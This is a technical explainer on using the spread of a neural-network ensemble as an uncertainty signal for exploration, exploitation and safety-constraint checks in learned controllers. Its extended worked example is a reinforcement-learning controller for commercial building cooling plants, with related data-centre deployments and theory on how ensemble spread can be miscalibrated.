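# Ensemble standard deviation as an uncertainty signal for exploration and constraint checks in learned controllers

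## What an ensemble is and how a controller uses its spread

A learned controller chooses actions for a machine using predictions fitted to recorded data. These predictions tend to be good where data are plentiful but can be badly wrong elsewhere, and a single neural network gives no reliable sign of when they are wrong. Engineers therefore often train several networks, called an ensemble, on the same prediction task and compare their predictions. The standard deviation of the predictions is a rough measure of how well the data determine the answer, and a controller can use it to decide which actions to try, which to prefer and which to reject.

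### A cooling plant as the example

The example here is a simplified plant that chills water for a large building's air conditioning. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a learned controller that ran two real plants of this kind and saved about 9% and 13% of the energy. Pumps send cold water round the building, where it takes up heat, and chillers cool it again when it returns. The water must not leave the plant warmer than 45°F.

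Every five minutes the controller receives the *state*, s, which consists of sensor readings such as temperatures, flow rates, and which machines are running. The *action*, a, is a set of settings, such as each chiller's target temperature and the number of pumps to run. The *objective* is to use little energy, so the reward r for each step is the negative of the energy used. The 45°F limit on the water temperature is a *constraint*. A limit on the action itself is easy to respect because the controller can check the action before sending it, but the controller has to predict the water temperature that will result.

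It can do so in two ways. A *value function*, Q, predicts the long-run return of an action directly:

$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}r_t \;\middle|\; s_0=s,\ a_0=a\right]$$

Here γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards, and T is how far ahead the sum runs. Luo and colleagues drop the discount, look a fixed time ahead, and give the network an extra output for each sensor reading that has a limit. For the water temperature, that output is the highest reading within that time.

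A *dynamics model* predicts only the next state from the current state and action. To predict further ahead, the controller feeds each predicted state back into the model and adds up the rewards. The controller in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) compares many action sequences this way, carries out the first action of the best one, and then plans again. Ensembles can consist of either kind of network.

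### The mean and the spread

An ensemble is a set of M networks, its *members*, with the same task and the same training data. In the cooling controller every member has the same architecture, but starts from different random weights and receives the data in a different order. These differences wash out where the data pin the answer down and persist where they do not. If f_m(s, a) is the prediction of member m, the ensemble's mean and spread are

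$$\mu(s,a)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}f_m(s,a),\qquad \sigma(s,a)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bigl(f_m(s,a)-\mu(s,a)\bigr)^2}$$

Suppose five ensemble members predict the highest water temperature over the next 15 minutes (the numbers are invented). For an action that the plant has often taken in similar weather, their predictions are 43.8, 43.9, 44.0, 44.1 and 44.2°F. The mean is 44.0°F and the squared deviations add up to 0.10, so σ = √(0.10/5), or about 0.14°F. For an action unlike anything in the records, their predictions are 41.5, 43.0, 44.0, 45.5 and 46.0°F. The mean is again 44.0°F, but the squared deviations add up to 13.5, so σ is about 1.64°F.

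A controller that looked only at μ would treat the two actions alike, as one degree inside the limit. Yet two of the five members put the second action over it. (Some software divides by M − 1 instead of M, which turns 1.64 into 1.84. That matters little as long as nobody switches after tuning the controller.)

The share of true outcomes that fall inside a predicted interval is the interval's *coverage*. The coverage of μ ± 2σ has to be measured against real outcomes, because the formula for σ doesn't guarantee the roughly 95% that a normal distribution would give.

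### Two kinds of uncertainty

*Epistemic* uncertainty comes from not knowing the right function, while *aleatoric* uncertainty comes from chance in the outcome, such as a crowd entering the building or noise in a sensor. Aleatoric uncertainty would remain even for someone who knew the true distribution of outcomes (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026, *probly*).

An ensemble can keep the two apart if each member outputs a noise variance v_m as well as a mean μ_m. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, train networks of this kind and treat the ensemble as an equal mixture of its members. The variance of that mixture splits into two terms:

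$$\text{total variance}=\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m v_m}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m(\mu_m-\mu)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

This is the law of total variance. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) credits its use for this purpose to Depeweg and others in 2018. The spread σ is the square root of the second term alone. If every member in the example also predicted noise with a standard deviation of 0.5°F, the total variance would be 0.25 + 0.02 = 0.27 for the familiar action and 0.25 + 2.70 = 2.95 for the unfamiliar one. Nearly all the uncertainty would come from chance for the familiar action and from lack of knowledge for the unfamiliar one.

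Each ensemble member in the cooling controller predicts a single number, so the spread between members doesn't include the noise. With normally distributed noise of 0.5°F, the familiar action would still send the water past 45°F about one time in forty, even though its σ of 0.14 suggests a comfortable margin. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues warned against relying on the variance of single-number networks, which was already a common shortcut in 2016. On a toy problem with 20 noisy points from a cubic curve, that variance captured the uncertainty less well than networks that also learned the noise. Their criticism applies to total uncertainty, so a controller that needs only the epistemic part still has reason to use only the spread of the members' means.

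The spread of the means is meant to capture epistemic uncertainty, but Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that an ensemble's disagreement can vanish while real ignorance remains. Young also disputes the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove, since more data of the same sort may be useless. For example, ten years of logs with one pump running may not reveal what two pumps would do, but an hour of logs with both running might.

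### Support and distribution shift

The *support* of a data set is the region of states and actions it covers. Logs from a rule-based controller can cover many kinds of weather and still have narrow support, because the rules keep choosing the same few actions. Luo and colleagues found this in their historical data, where many actions never changed.

*Distribution shift* is any difference between the training data and what the controller meets in use. Some of it comes from outside, such as changes in the weather or ageing equipment. The controller causes the rest by searching for the action with the best predicted value, because some of the best predictions are too favourable. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a policy (the rule by which a controller chooses actions) will learn to pick actions outside the data if the value function wrongly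 rates them highly. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) attributes overestimates in the value function to the maximisation step in training, which takes the highest value over all possible next actions, including combinations absent from the data.

The size of the search makes this worse. The cooling controller scores up to 100,000 candidate actions at each step. If only one in ten thousand had a large error in the favourable direction, about ten candidates could get the top score because of such an error. One bad choice can also lead to another, because the policy may then reach states outside the data too. According to *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this can end in catastrophic failure.

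Running several networks is worth the extra computation mostly on inputs outside the support of the training data. Hofman and colleagues compared methods on image classification. A single network was highly competitive at abstaining on images it would probably get wrong, but deep ensembles clearly beat it at detecting images from far outside the training data. These results come from image classifiers rather than controllers, but a controller that searches widely faces the second problem more than the first.

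### Three uses of one number

In the first two rows of the table, μ and σ describe the predicted score, where higher is better (for the plant, the score is negative predicted energy use). In the third row, they describe the constrained quantity, here the water temperature, and u is its limit. The *margin multiplier* k sets the weight given to the spread. Luo and colleagues call it α and set it to 1.

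| Use | Rule | Effect of a large spread |
|---|---|---|
| Explore | Favour actions with a high μ + kσ | The action becomes more attractive |
| Exploit | Take the action with the highest μ − kσ | The action becomes less attractive |
| Check a constraint | Keep the action only if μ + kσ ≤ u | The action is more likely to fail |

The first rule is *optimistic* because it treats uncertainty as a reason to try an action. The other two are *pessimistic* and treat uncertainty as a reason to avoid one. The constraint check adds kσ to μ because the danger is a high temperature. For a lower limit l, the test becomes μ − kσ ≥ l.

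Three invented actions show the rules at work, with k = 1:

- Action A has a predicted temperature of 44.0 ± 0.14°F and a predicted power draw of 500 ± 5 kW.
- Action B has 43.0 ± 0.5°F and 505 ± 30 kW.
- Action C has 44.0 ± 1.64°F and 480 ± 40 kW.

The controller checks the constraint first. A and B pass, at 44.14 and 43.5, but C fails, at 45.64, although it has the lowest predicted power draw. To exploit, the controller compares −505 for A with −535 for B and chooses A. To explore, it compares −495 for A with −475 for B and chooses B. If no action had passed the check, the cooling controller would have returned control of the plant to the earlier rule-based system, an example of a *fallback controller*.

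### Why the sign can change

A controller can add σ in one rule and subtract it in another without contradiction because the rules apply to different decisions. In the cooling controller, the constraint check uses the spread of the temperature prediction, while the exploration and exploitation rules use the spread of the energy prediction. The controller explores in 5% of steps and exploits in the rest.

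The right sign for the spread depends on how much harm a mistake does and what the controller gains from it. If action B turns out to waste energy, the plant loses a few kilowatt-hours but gains a measurement where it had none, which improves later predictions nearby. When the controller is exploiting instead of gathering measurements, a large spread mainly indicates that the attractive prediction its search has found may be wrong. A breach of the temperature limit does harm whatever the controller learns from it. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) build a controller that tolerates poor performance during learning but not unsafe behaviour. It adds the ensemble's spread to the predicted reward when planning what to explore, and to the predicted cost when deciding whether to switch to a safe fallback. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics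 Learning* (2025) makes the same distinction. Its policy must be safe under every model that is consistent with the data, but it may plan with an optimistic one, because any surprise provides information.

Kim, Mun and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Active Exploration and Uncertainty-Aware Deployment Using Probabilistic Ensemble Neural Network Dynamics*, argue that a controller needs both exploration and caution. Their robot first seeks out uncertain states to collect data, then uses the same ensemble to avoid the uncertainty that remains. The finished controller still needs caution because exploration never removes all uncertainty, and caution is of little use if the model learned from the wrong data. The two phases measure uncertainty differently. Exploration should follow only epistemic uncertainty, or the robot will keep returning to states that are merely noisy. During deployment, the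 robot should avoid both epistemic uncertainty and noise, since an unpredictable outcome is dangerous whatever its source.

Exploration and the constraint check can still conflict. Action C may be safe and the cheapest of the three, but the constraint check prevents the controller from testing it. The ensemble's spread for C can shrink only indirectly, as the controller tries similar actions that the check permits.

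### Where the method came from

Gaussian processes attach an error bar to every prediction and learn from little data, but, as Chua and colleagues explain, they scale poorly to many inputs and often model abrupt changes badly. A single neural network can handle many inputs and abrupt changes, but it overfits small data sets. Even if it predicts its own variance, that variance is arbitrary away from the training data.

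*Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband et al., 2016) used an ensemble to explore. Its network for playing Atari games had ten output branches, each with its own estimate of Q. At the start of each episode, the program picked one branch at random and followed it to the end, so it tried whole strategies instead of scattered random moves. Across 49 games, it reached human performance about 30% faster on average than the standard method. Picking a branch this way doesn't use the standard deviation. But the paper also suggests letting the branches vote on actions and using the split in the vote to measure uncertainty, which it says could be crucial where a poorly understood action is dangerous.

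Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, who studied prediction rather than control, showed that a few ordinary networks, five by default, could match or beat more elaborate methods at estimating uncertainty. Random starting weights and shuffled data made the members different enough. They also proposed turning to a person or a simpler model when confidence is low, much as the cooling plant returns to its old rules. In 2018 Chua and colleagues built dynamics models from ensembles of five such networks. They noted that the epistemic part of the uncertainty would be especially useful for directing exploration, but left that to future work.

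## A complete example from the cooling of two commercial buildings

Luo and colleagues, most of whom worked at DeepMind and Google, built the cooling controller with Trane, which makes cooling equipment and building controls. Trane also provided the rule-based controllers that the new one had to outperform. The controller ran on live plants, so its history includes both the savings and the faults that the engineers found.

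### What the ten networks predict

The ensemble has ten members, each with 62 inputs and 25 outputs. The inputs are 50 sensor readings and the 12 settings that make up an action. One output is the plant's average power draw over the next 15 minutes. Each of the other 24 is the highest value of a reading that has an upper limit or the lowest value of a reading that has a lower limit.

Training is ordinary regression on logged data. For each five-minute record, the software looks up how much power the plant drew over the following 15 minutes and how high or low the constrained readings went, and the networks learn to predict those numbers. Many reinforcement learning methods compute the training target partly from the network's own prediction for the next step, and errors can build up when the data come from a fixed log. Luo and colleagues avoided such targets partly for this reason. They also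 found that building managers understood a fixed horizon more easily than a discount. The drawback of the simpler method is that the networks predict what will happen if the plant returns, after the action, to the policy that produced the logs. This probably matters little over 15 minutes.

A month of operation yields about 10,000 examples, which is not many for networks with 62 inputs. The engineers retrained the ensemble every day with the newest data, so its predictions for an action that the controller tried one day could have a smaller spread the next.

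### From 100,000 candidates to one action

At each step the controller has about one minute to choose an action. It first lists candidates. Even with only four values for each continuous setting, there would be about ten million combinations, so it builds them one setting at a time and drops any that break one of the 59 limits on the settings themselves. It keeps at most about 100,000 candidates, most of them close to the current settings and a few further away.

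All ten networks then evaluate every candidate. Let μ_E and σ_E be the mean and spread of the predicted power, and μ_j and σ_j those of constrained reading j, whose limit is u_j. From the set of candidates 𝒜 the controller keeps

$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}=\{a\in\mathcal{A}:\ \mu_j(s,a)+k\,\sigma_j(s,a)\le u_j\ \text{ for every } j\}$$

with the sign reversed for lower limits, as before. Luo and colleagues would have had to put a price on each violation if they had used a penalty instead of a filter, and they found such prices very hard to get from the people who ran the buildings.

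To exploit, the controller takes the surviving action with the lowest pessimistic estimate of power:

$$a=\arg\min_{a\in\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}}\bigl(\mu_E(s,a)+k\,\sigma_E(s,a)\bigr)$$

To explore, as it does in 5% of steps, it draws an action at random with probabilities that favour a low optimistic estimate:

$$P(a)=\frac{\exp\bigl[\beta\,(-\mu_E(s,a)+k\,\sigma_E(s,a))\bigr]}{\sum_{a'\in\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}}\exp\bigl[\beta\,(-\mu_E(s,a')+k\,\sigma_E(s,a'))\bigr]}$$

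This second formula is a *softmax*. As before, k is 1. The parameter β, which sets how strongly the draw favours the best scores, is 0.01.

Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning*, reviewed 104 papers on field tests of advanced heating and cooling control. Among the reinforcement learning papers, the most common ways to explore were taking exploratory actions on a fixed share of steps and drawing actions from a softmax distribution. The cooling controller combines the two and adds a bonus for ensemble spread.

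That bonus is weak. If the scores are in kilowatts, an action must score 100 kW higher than another to be about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. If the software scored rescaled predictions instead (the networks train on targets in units of standard deviations), the draw would be almost uniform. Either way, an exploratory step is close to a random pick from the actions that passed the constraint check. It uses little extra energy mainly because most candidates are small changes to the current settings.

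Chillers must not switch on and off more than once in two hours, so turning one off safely requires a two-hour forecast. Because the networks predict only 15 minutes ahead, Luo and colleagues wrote separate rules for the number of chillers to run and left the other settings to the networks. These rules don't use the ensemble's spread, although the number of chillers running has a large effect on energy use.

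### Four actions worked through

The four actions below are invented and separate from the three in the earlier example. The water temperature limit is again 45°F, and k = 1.

| Action | Power (kW) | Temperature (°F) | Temperature + spread | Passes? | Power + spread | Power − spread | Chance when exploring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 ± 5 | 44.0 ± 0.3 | 44.3 | Yes | 305 | 295 | 0.28 |
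| B | 285 ± 12 | 44.6 ± 0.3 | 44.9 | Yes | 297 | 273 | 0.35 |
| C | 280 ± 6 | 44.8 ± 0.5 | 45.3 | No | – | – | – |
| D | 295 ± 30 | 43.5 ± 1.0 | 44.5 | Yes | 325 | 265 | 0.38 |

The constraint check rejects C. Of the rest, B has the lowest sum of power and spread, so the controller chooses B when it exploits. When it explores, the softmax weights for A, B and D are e^−2.95, e^−2.73 and e^−2.65, which give the probabilities in the last column (they add up to 1.01 because of rounding). D is the most likely choice because its power is the least certain. Without the bonus for spread, its probability would be 0.33 instead of 0.38.

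A check on the mean temperature alone would have passed C, whose mean was 44.8°F, and the controller would have chosen it. If the spread were an accurate measure of error and the errors were normally distributed, C would have had about a one in three chance of breaking the limit, against one in eleven for B. Choosing B over C uses 5 kW more power. With k = 2, only A would pass.

The penalty on uncertain power doesn't change the choice here, because B also has the lowest mean of the three remaining options. If D's mean were 280 kW, a controller that used only the mean would pick D, but the pessimistic rule would still pick B. With the penalty included, B's power is 297 kW and D's would be 310 kW.

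Exploration raises average power by only about 0.4 kW in this case, or roughly 0.14%. An exploratory draw averages about 293 kW, which is 8 kW more than B, and the controller explores at one step in twenty.

### Returning control to the old rules

The rule-based controller ran both plants by default. The new controller could send recommendations at any time, but they had no effect until an operator flipped a switch. Even then, the building's management system checked each action and could change it before passing it to the equipment.

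Control went back to the rules automatically if a reading broke its limit by more than a set tolerance, or if the new controller produced no action. Either team could also switch the new controller off if its recommendations looked wrong. Someone at Trane then had to switch it back on by hand.

In principle, a large spread can leave the controller without an action, because if every candidate is unfamiliar, every margin is wide and nothing passes. In the cases that Luo and colleagues describe, however, some control steps produced no actions because the limits contradicted one another. The managers had never before had to write their limits as formulas, and one formula combined several sensor readings with values that the managers might change over time. Comparing the two controllers' decisions exposed other mistakes in the limits, which sometimes barred the new controller from actions that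 the rule-based controller took. The engineers went through these cases with Trane and relaxed the limits.

The set of safe actions may therefore be empty either because the ensemble's predictions are too uncertain or because the limits are impossible to meet. The fallback handles both cases safely, but more data would fix only the first.

### Two three-month tests

One test was at a university, where the plant cooled several buildings. The other was in a building with a shopping centre, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Each lasted three months, between the hot and cold seasons, when the weather was changing.

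The two controllers alternated daily so that both ran in similar weather and on similar days of the week. Luo and colleagues discarded the first two hours after each switch so that one controller's effects would not count towards the other's results. They then grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, compared the controllers within each group, and averaged the differences, weighting each group by the time spent in it. This comparison gave the savings of about 9% and 13%.

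The rules were a fairly strong baseline, because Trane had tuned them while preparing the plants for the tests. Savings grew during one of the tests. This may be due to more training data, software fixes made during the test, or the arrival of autumn, since the controller saved most in cool weather and at low load. When the plant runs near full capacity, there is less to optimise. One of the controller's better strategies was running the cooling towers harder, which used more power there but saved a larger amount in the chillers.

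The constraint results come from one of the two tests. The new controller kept each reading within its limit most of the time, about as often as the rule-based controller did. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them, and the engineers later corrected those limits. These results are evidence that the whole system was about as safe as the one it replaced. They don't show that a margin of one ensemble standard deviation was the right size, because the local checks, the rules for the number of chillers and the revised limits also affected the results.

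Luo and colleagues ran no *ablation*, a test that removes one component to see what it contributed. Equipment, weather and sensors all changed during the tests, so each variant would have needed a long run alongside the full controller, and there was no time for that. The tests compared one complete system, including months of work by cooling experts, with another, so nobody knows how much of the 9% or 13% energy saving came from the ensemble's spread. A version with k = 0 might have saved the same energy, or saved more while breaking more limits.

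Savings of this size don't require an ensemble either. Khabbazi and colleagues found average energy savings of 13% in tests that controlled a whole commercial building and compared the result with measurements of the old controller. Most of the papers they reviewed tested model predictive control, which plans ahead with an explicit model of the building, and two-thirds of those used simple linear models. They judged that 71% of the papers used methods that may give unreliable savings, such as comparing with a simulated baseline or controlling only a few rooms. The tests of the cooling controller didn't use a simulated baseline and lasted well over the month that Khabbazi and colleagues recommend. The savings therefore look credible, but they are little evidence of how useful σ was.

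### Networks that ignored the action

The networks in early versions of the ensemble predicted energy use well but ignored the action completely, so they were useless for choosing between actions. The usual measure of accuracy did not reveal this fault. It arose because the historical logs had narrow support and covered less than a year, and a network could predict energy use over that period accurately from the weather and the load alone.

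The engineers found the fault by changing one setting at a time and watching the predictions. They then turned this into a set of unit tests, which are small automatic checks of one behaviour each. For example, records from similar weather showed that two chillers used more power than one at a load of about 200 tons (a ton of cooling is about 3.5 kW), but less at 800 tons. A test took a real record with two chillers running, changed the input to one, and compared the predicted change in power with the change expected from the records and the experts. The early networks' predictions did not change at all.

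The team wrote down a few dozen such relationships and combined the results in one score:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\frac{1}{D_r}\sum_{d=1}^{D_r}\frac{\bigl|\Delta^{\text{pred}}_{d,r}-\Delta^{\text{exp}}_{d,r}\bigr|}{n_r}$$

Here R is the number of relationships, D_r is the number of records used to test relationship r, and the two Δ terms are the predicted and expected changes. The scale n_r keeps relationships with large numbers from dominating the score. Lower scores are better, and the score became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model.

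Luo and colleagues don't report what the spread was while the networks ignored the action, but the formulas suggest an answer. If every member ignores the action, then f_m(s, a) is the same for all a, and so are μ and σ. The four actions in the table might all come out at 290 ± 5 kW and 44.2 ± 0.3°F. All of them, including C, would pass the constraint check. They would tie when the controller exploits, and each would have a one in four chance of being chosen when it explores. In weather that the plant had often run in, σ would be small even for an action that nobody had ever tried, because σ would depend on how familiar the weather was and not on the action.

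This inference assumes that each member's prediction does not respond to the action. The mean could be just as flat if some members predicted that an untried setting would raise power and others predicted a decrease, but the spread would then grow, as it should. Running the unit tests on each member separately would distinguish the two cases.

The engineers' first remedy was to reduce the networks' inputs. They used only 50 of the 176 available sensor readings and divided each network into parts, so that each group of outputs received only the readings and settings relevant to it. For instance, predicting a flow rate may require little more than the flow setting and a few readings near the pump. These changes sometimes increased the ordinary prediction error, but the team accepted this because the networks responded more correctly to actions.

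The networks still could not learn some effects, including how the number of condenser water pumps (which carry heat from the chillers to the cooling towers) affected energy use, although these pumps draw a lot of power. The engineers suspected that the rule-based controller's fixed rules had tied the pumps so closely to other conditions that no network could separate the effects. So they trained only on the new controller's records, even though the old ones were about ten times as numerous.

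The new controller's own records covered a much wider range of actions, but they accumulated slowly, because the plant produces about 300 records a day and the new controller ran only every other day in the tests. At a 5% exploration rate, a day of control contains about 14 exploratory steps, so much of the variety must have come from ordinary exploitation, as the controller's preferred action changed while the ensemble learned. Discarding the old records also removed data on weather and loads that the new controller had not yet encountered. Luo and colleagues don't quantify the effect of this loss.

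### Sensors and equipment that change

A plant changes while the networks learn about it. Mineral deposits and dirt gradually make a chiller less efficient, and cleaning restores its performance at once. Temperature sensors drift, and their readings jump when someone recalibrates them. Luo and colleagues could see the drift when only one chiller was running, because the sensor in that chiller and the one in the shared outlet pipe should then have given almost the same reading but often didn't.

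In one case, a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor in the shared pipe, where the 45°F limit applied. When the chiller was set to 45°F, the water therefore measured 43°F in the shared pipe. The controller learned that it could compensate by setting the chiller to 47°F, which saved energy and still met the limit.

That lesson holds only while the sensor is wrong. If a technician corrected it, a setting of 47°F would produce water at 47°F, two degrees over the limit. All ten networks would have learned the old relationship from the same records, so they would probably all predict that the setting was safe. Ensembles generally have this weakness under distribution shift. Daily retraining would help, but the old records would outnumber the new ones for some time. Until the networks learned the new relationship, protection would depend on controls outside the ensemble, such as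 the automatic return to the old rules after a large violation.

### Google's data centres in 2018

The cooling controller grew out of an earlier system for Google's own data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how Google moved from software that advised human operators to software that controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes, the newer software read thousands of sensors, predicted the results of possible actions and sent the best one to the data centre. It improved energy efficiency over historical performance by 12% at launch and by about 30% nine months later.

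The system had eight safeguards. One removed actions in which the software had low confidence. The others were:

- continuous monitoring for broken constraints
- automatic return to a neutral state after a violation
- smooth transfers of control
- a check of each action both by the software in the cloud and by the local control system
- constant communication between the two
- a rule-based backup
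- a human override that was always available

Only one of the eight depends on an estimate of uncertainty. Most of the others would still work if that estimate were wrong.

Gamble and Gao don't explain how they calculated confidence. However they did it, removing uncertain actions outright differs from adding a margin. In the four-action example, suppose the controller discarded any action whose temperature spread was above 0.7°F and then checked only the mean against the limit. It would discard D, whose mean is 1.5°F below the limit, and keep C, whose mean is 0.2°F below it. The margin rule keeps D and discards C because it compares the uncertainty with the distance to the limit.

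*A Safe and Data-efficient Model-based Reinforcement Learning System for HVAC Control* (Ding, An and colleagues, 2024) tested a cutoff of the first kind in detail, though only in a simulated five-zone office. Its controller discards plans whose first action is too uncertain, considers uncertainty again when scoring the rest, and switches to a default controller if no plan survives. The cutoff was set by comparing the model's confidence with its actual errors on historical data. On average, comfort violations were about 12% lower than with earlier learned controllers, for similar energy use. The uncertainty came from a Gaussian process that had already learned from other buildings, so it needed seven days of data from the building it was controlling, compared with 183 days for an earlier controller based on an ensemble of networks.

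Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, doesn't count Google's system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it may have been predictive control and no public primary source settles the matter. The survey does count the tests in the two commercial buildings, but as field experiments rather than a broad rollout. Luo and colleagues say that their core algorithm, which they call reinforcement learning, is similar to Google's, which is some evidence that Google's was reinforcement learning too. Reinforcement learning and predictive control differ little when the horizon is 15 minutes and the controller learns by regression on logged outcomes, and the label doesn't change how a controller should use uncertainty.

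The two systems differed more in their data. Google's training set grew from about 12 million examples to more than 80 million in those nine months, while a commercial building produced about 10,000 a month. Data centres also have steadier cooling demand. These differences made the algorithm's success in data centres weaker evidence that it would also work in a shopping centre.

### Later deployments

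Learned control of cooling has spread since 2022, but public accounts rarely show whether the controllers used ensemble spread. Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes training on historical and simulated data, because learning on the live system risked overheating. ACHR News' *Trane Technologies and AWS Collaborate to Accelerate Energy Efficiency and Building Decarbonization* (2025) reports that in December 2025 Trane and Amazon announced results from three grocery warehouses using a control system from BrainBox AI, which Trane had acquired. The companies put the reduction in energy use at nearly 15%. Such figures are hard to compare, and Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings may be a poor guide to what another operator can achieve.

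The most detailed later account is *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by Zhan, Zhu and colleagues. They controlled the air-cooling units in a commercial data centre in China for more than 2,000 hours during 2024. The operator first let them control four of the eleven units in a room, then six, then all of them. The ratio of cooling energy to server energy fell by 14% to 21%, and the team observed no breach of the temperature limits.

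The method they describe keeps the policy close to the logged actions and trains the model to respect a symmetry of physical laws, under which the same equations should hold with time running backwards. It doesn't use disagreement between networks, so good results in a live plant with narrow historical data are possible without ensemble spread.

Zhan and colleagues were also able to run an ablation, which had not been possible in the two commercial buildings. They built a small test room with 22 servers and one cooling unit, where a mistake would do little harm, and ran their controller with and without the symmetry requirement for six hours at a time. The controller was much more energy efficient with the requirement, at both low and high server loads. A similar comparison between k = 0 and k = 1 would begin to show what the spread contributes to a cooling controller.

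## Training the networks so that they disagree where data are missing

Ordinary training does not reward the members of an ensemble for disagreeing. Where data are missing, they disagree mostly because training has not removed all the differences that came from their random starting weights. The amount of disagreement depends partly on choices unrelated to the data, such as the size of the starting weights and the length of training, so these choices help determine whether σ is a usable safety margin.

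### What gradient descent leaves unchanged

The effect is easiest to see in a linear model, where the prediction for an input x is x·w and the model has more weights than there are records. Let the rows of the matrix X be the recorded inputs and let y hold the outcomes. Gradient descent on the squared error ½‖Xw − y‖² moves the weights at each step by a multiple of

$$-X^{\top}(Xw-y)$$

This is a weighted sum of the recorded inputs, so training can only move the weights within the *span* of those inputs, the set of all their weighted sums. The part of w perpendicular to the span keeps its starting value however long training lasts.

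Let Px be the component of x at right angles to the span, and let each starting weight come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s. (In this section s is the scale of the starting weights, not the state of the plant.) Once the model fits every record exactly, its prediction is

$$f(x)=x^{\top}X^{\top}(XX^{\top})^{-1}y+(Px)^{\top}w_0$$

where w₀ is the vector of starting weights. The first term is the same for every member. The second differs between members, and its variance is

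$$\sigma^2(x)=s^2\,\lVert Px\rVert^2$$

The outcomes y don't appear in this formula, so in the linear model the spread depends on where the records lie but not on what the sensors measured there.

Suppose the log contains a single record, with input (1, 0) and outcome 2. The first number might be the cooling load and the second the change in a pump setting from its usual value, which is 0 because nobody altered the setting. Training moves the first weight to 2 and leaves the second at its starting value. At the query (1, 1), each member therefore predicts 2 plus the starting value of its second weight, so the spread is 0.1 if s = 0.1 and 1 if s = 1, even though the data are the same. If the prediction were a temperature whose mean was half a degree inside its limit, then at k = 1 the action would pass the constraint check with s = 0.1 and fail it with s = 1.

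At (5, 0) the spread is zero, although the load is five times the largest load in the log. The members all extend the same straight line, so if the true relationship bends, they will all make the same error.

The linear model also suggests one possible reason why the action had little effect on the early cooling networks' predictions. When an input hardly varies in the log, its weights stay near their starting values. If those values are small, changing the input has little effect on any member's prediction and so adds little to the standard deviation across members.

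Real networks are not linear, but very wide ones behave almost as if they were linear in their weights during training. For such networks, He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, write the trained function as a part common to all members plus

$$\gamma(x)=f_0(x)-\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}f_0(X)$$

Here f₀ is the random function that the network computes before training, and Θ measures how strongly a training step at one input changes the prediction at another. The second term reconstructs f₀ from its values at the training inputs, so the difference is zero at those inputs and tends to be large where those values provide little information about f₀.

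### When the spread has the wrong size

In Bayesian statistics, uncertainty after seeing the data depends on a *prior*, the probability distribution of the weights before any data arrive. If the prior for each weight is normal with standard deviation τ and the records contain no noise, the correct variance at x is τ²‖Px‖². Young points out that the ensemble's variance is then wrong by a factor of (s/τ)². Its standard deviation is wrong by a factor of s/τ, which can be any positive number because s is a training setting and τ depends on the problem.

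Young checked the formula on a model with 60 weights and 20 records, using ensembles of 256 members and starting scales from about 0.03 to 10. The measured variance differed from s²‖Px‖² by a median of 1.9%. It matched the correct Bayesian value only where s equaled τ.

In this linear case the error is a single constant, so σ still ranks inputs correctly and a different k could compensate, but only if the prior gives every weight the same scale. If pump settings typically affect the temperature ten times as strongly as valve settings do, members whose initial weights have the same scale for both will disagree too little about pumps compared with valves, and no single k can correct that.

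Young's proof that the spread can vanish while uncertainty remains applies to networks that train on an endless stream of small tasks. Each network takes a set of observations as input and predicts a new outcome. For example, a network might train on countless simulated buildings and then receive a few days of readings from a real one. If the stream of tasks determines a single best prediction for every input, and training reliably finds it, all the members make the same prediction.

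In Young's example, a network receives 12 fair coin flips and has to predict an outcome that depends on a separate, hidden coin. The outcome is 1 with probability 0.9 if the hidden coin shows heads and 0.1 if it shows tails. The 12 flips carry no information about the hidden coin, so the best prediction is 50%. In ensembles of eight small networks, the average disagreement fell from 0.231 nats after 10 training steps to 0.00035 after 30,000. (A fair coin flip carries 0.693 nats of information.) The true epistemic uncertainty was 0.368 nats throughout, because the networks never received any information about the hidden coin. To represent that uncertainty, half the members would have had to predict 90% and half 10%, but training penalises both predictions more than a prediction of 50%.

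The theorem about the wrong scale covers a linear model that has more weights than records and trains on one fixed data set until it fits exactly. With no penalty on the weights, longer training doesn't shrink the spread in directions the data don't cover. The theorem about vanishing disagreement requires an endless supply of new tasks and a unique best predictor. According to Young, practical ensembles fall somewhere between these two cases. An ensemble that retrains on a plant's log is much closer to the first, so its engineers should worry more about an arbitrary scale than about disagreement vanishing completely.

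More data of the familiar kind may not help here, as with the ten years of logs from one pump. If only a small fraction η of the records depend on the hidden coin, the number of records needed to learn about it grows roughly as 1/η. More familiar data can even increase epistemic uncertainty. Young tested a Gaussian process whose scale outside the recorded range was unknown. As the number of records grew from 2 to 32, the epistemic uncertainty just outside that range rose from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats, because the extra records sharpened the prediction under each possible scale, so not knowing the scale mattered more.

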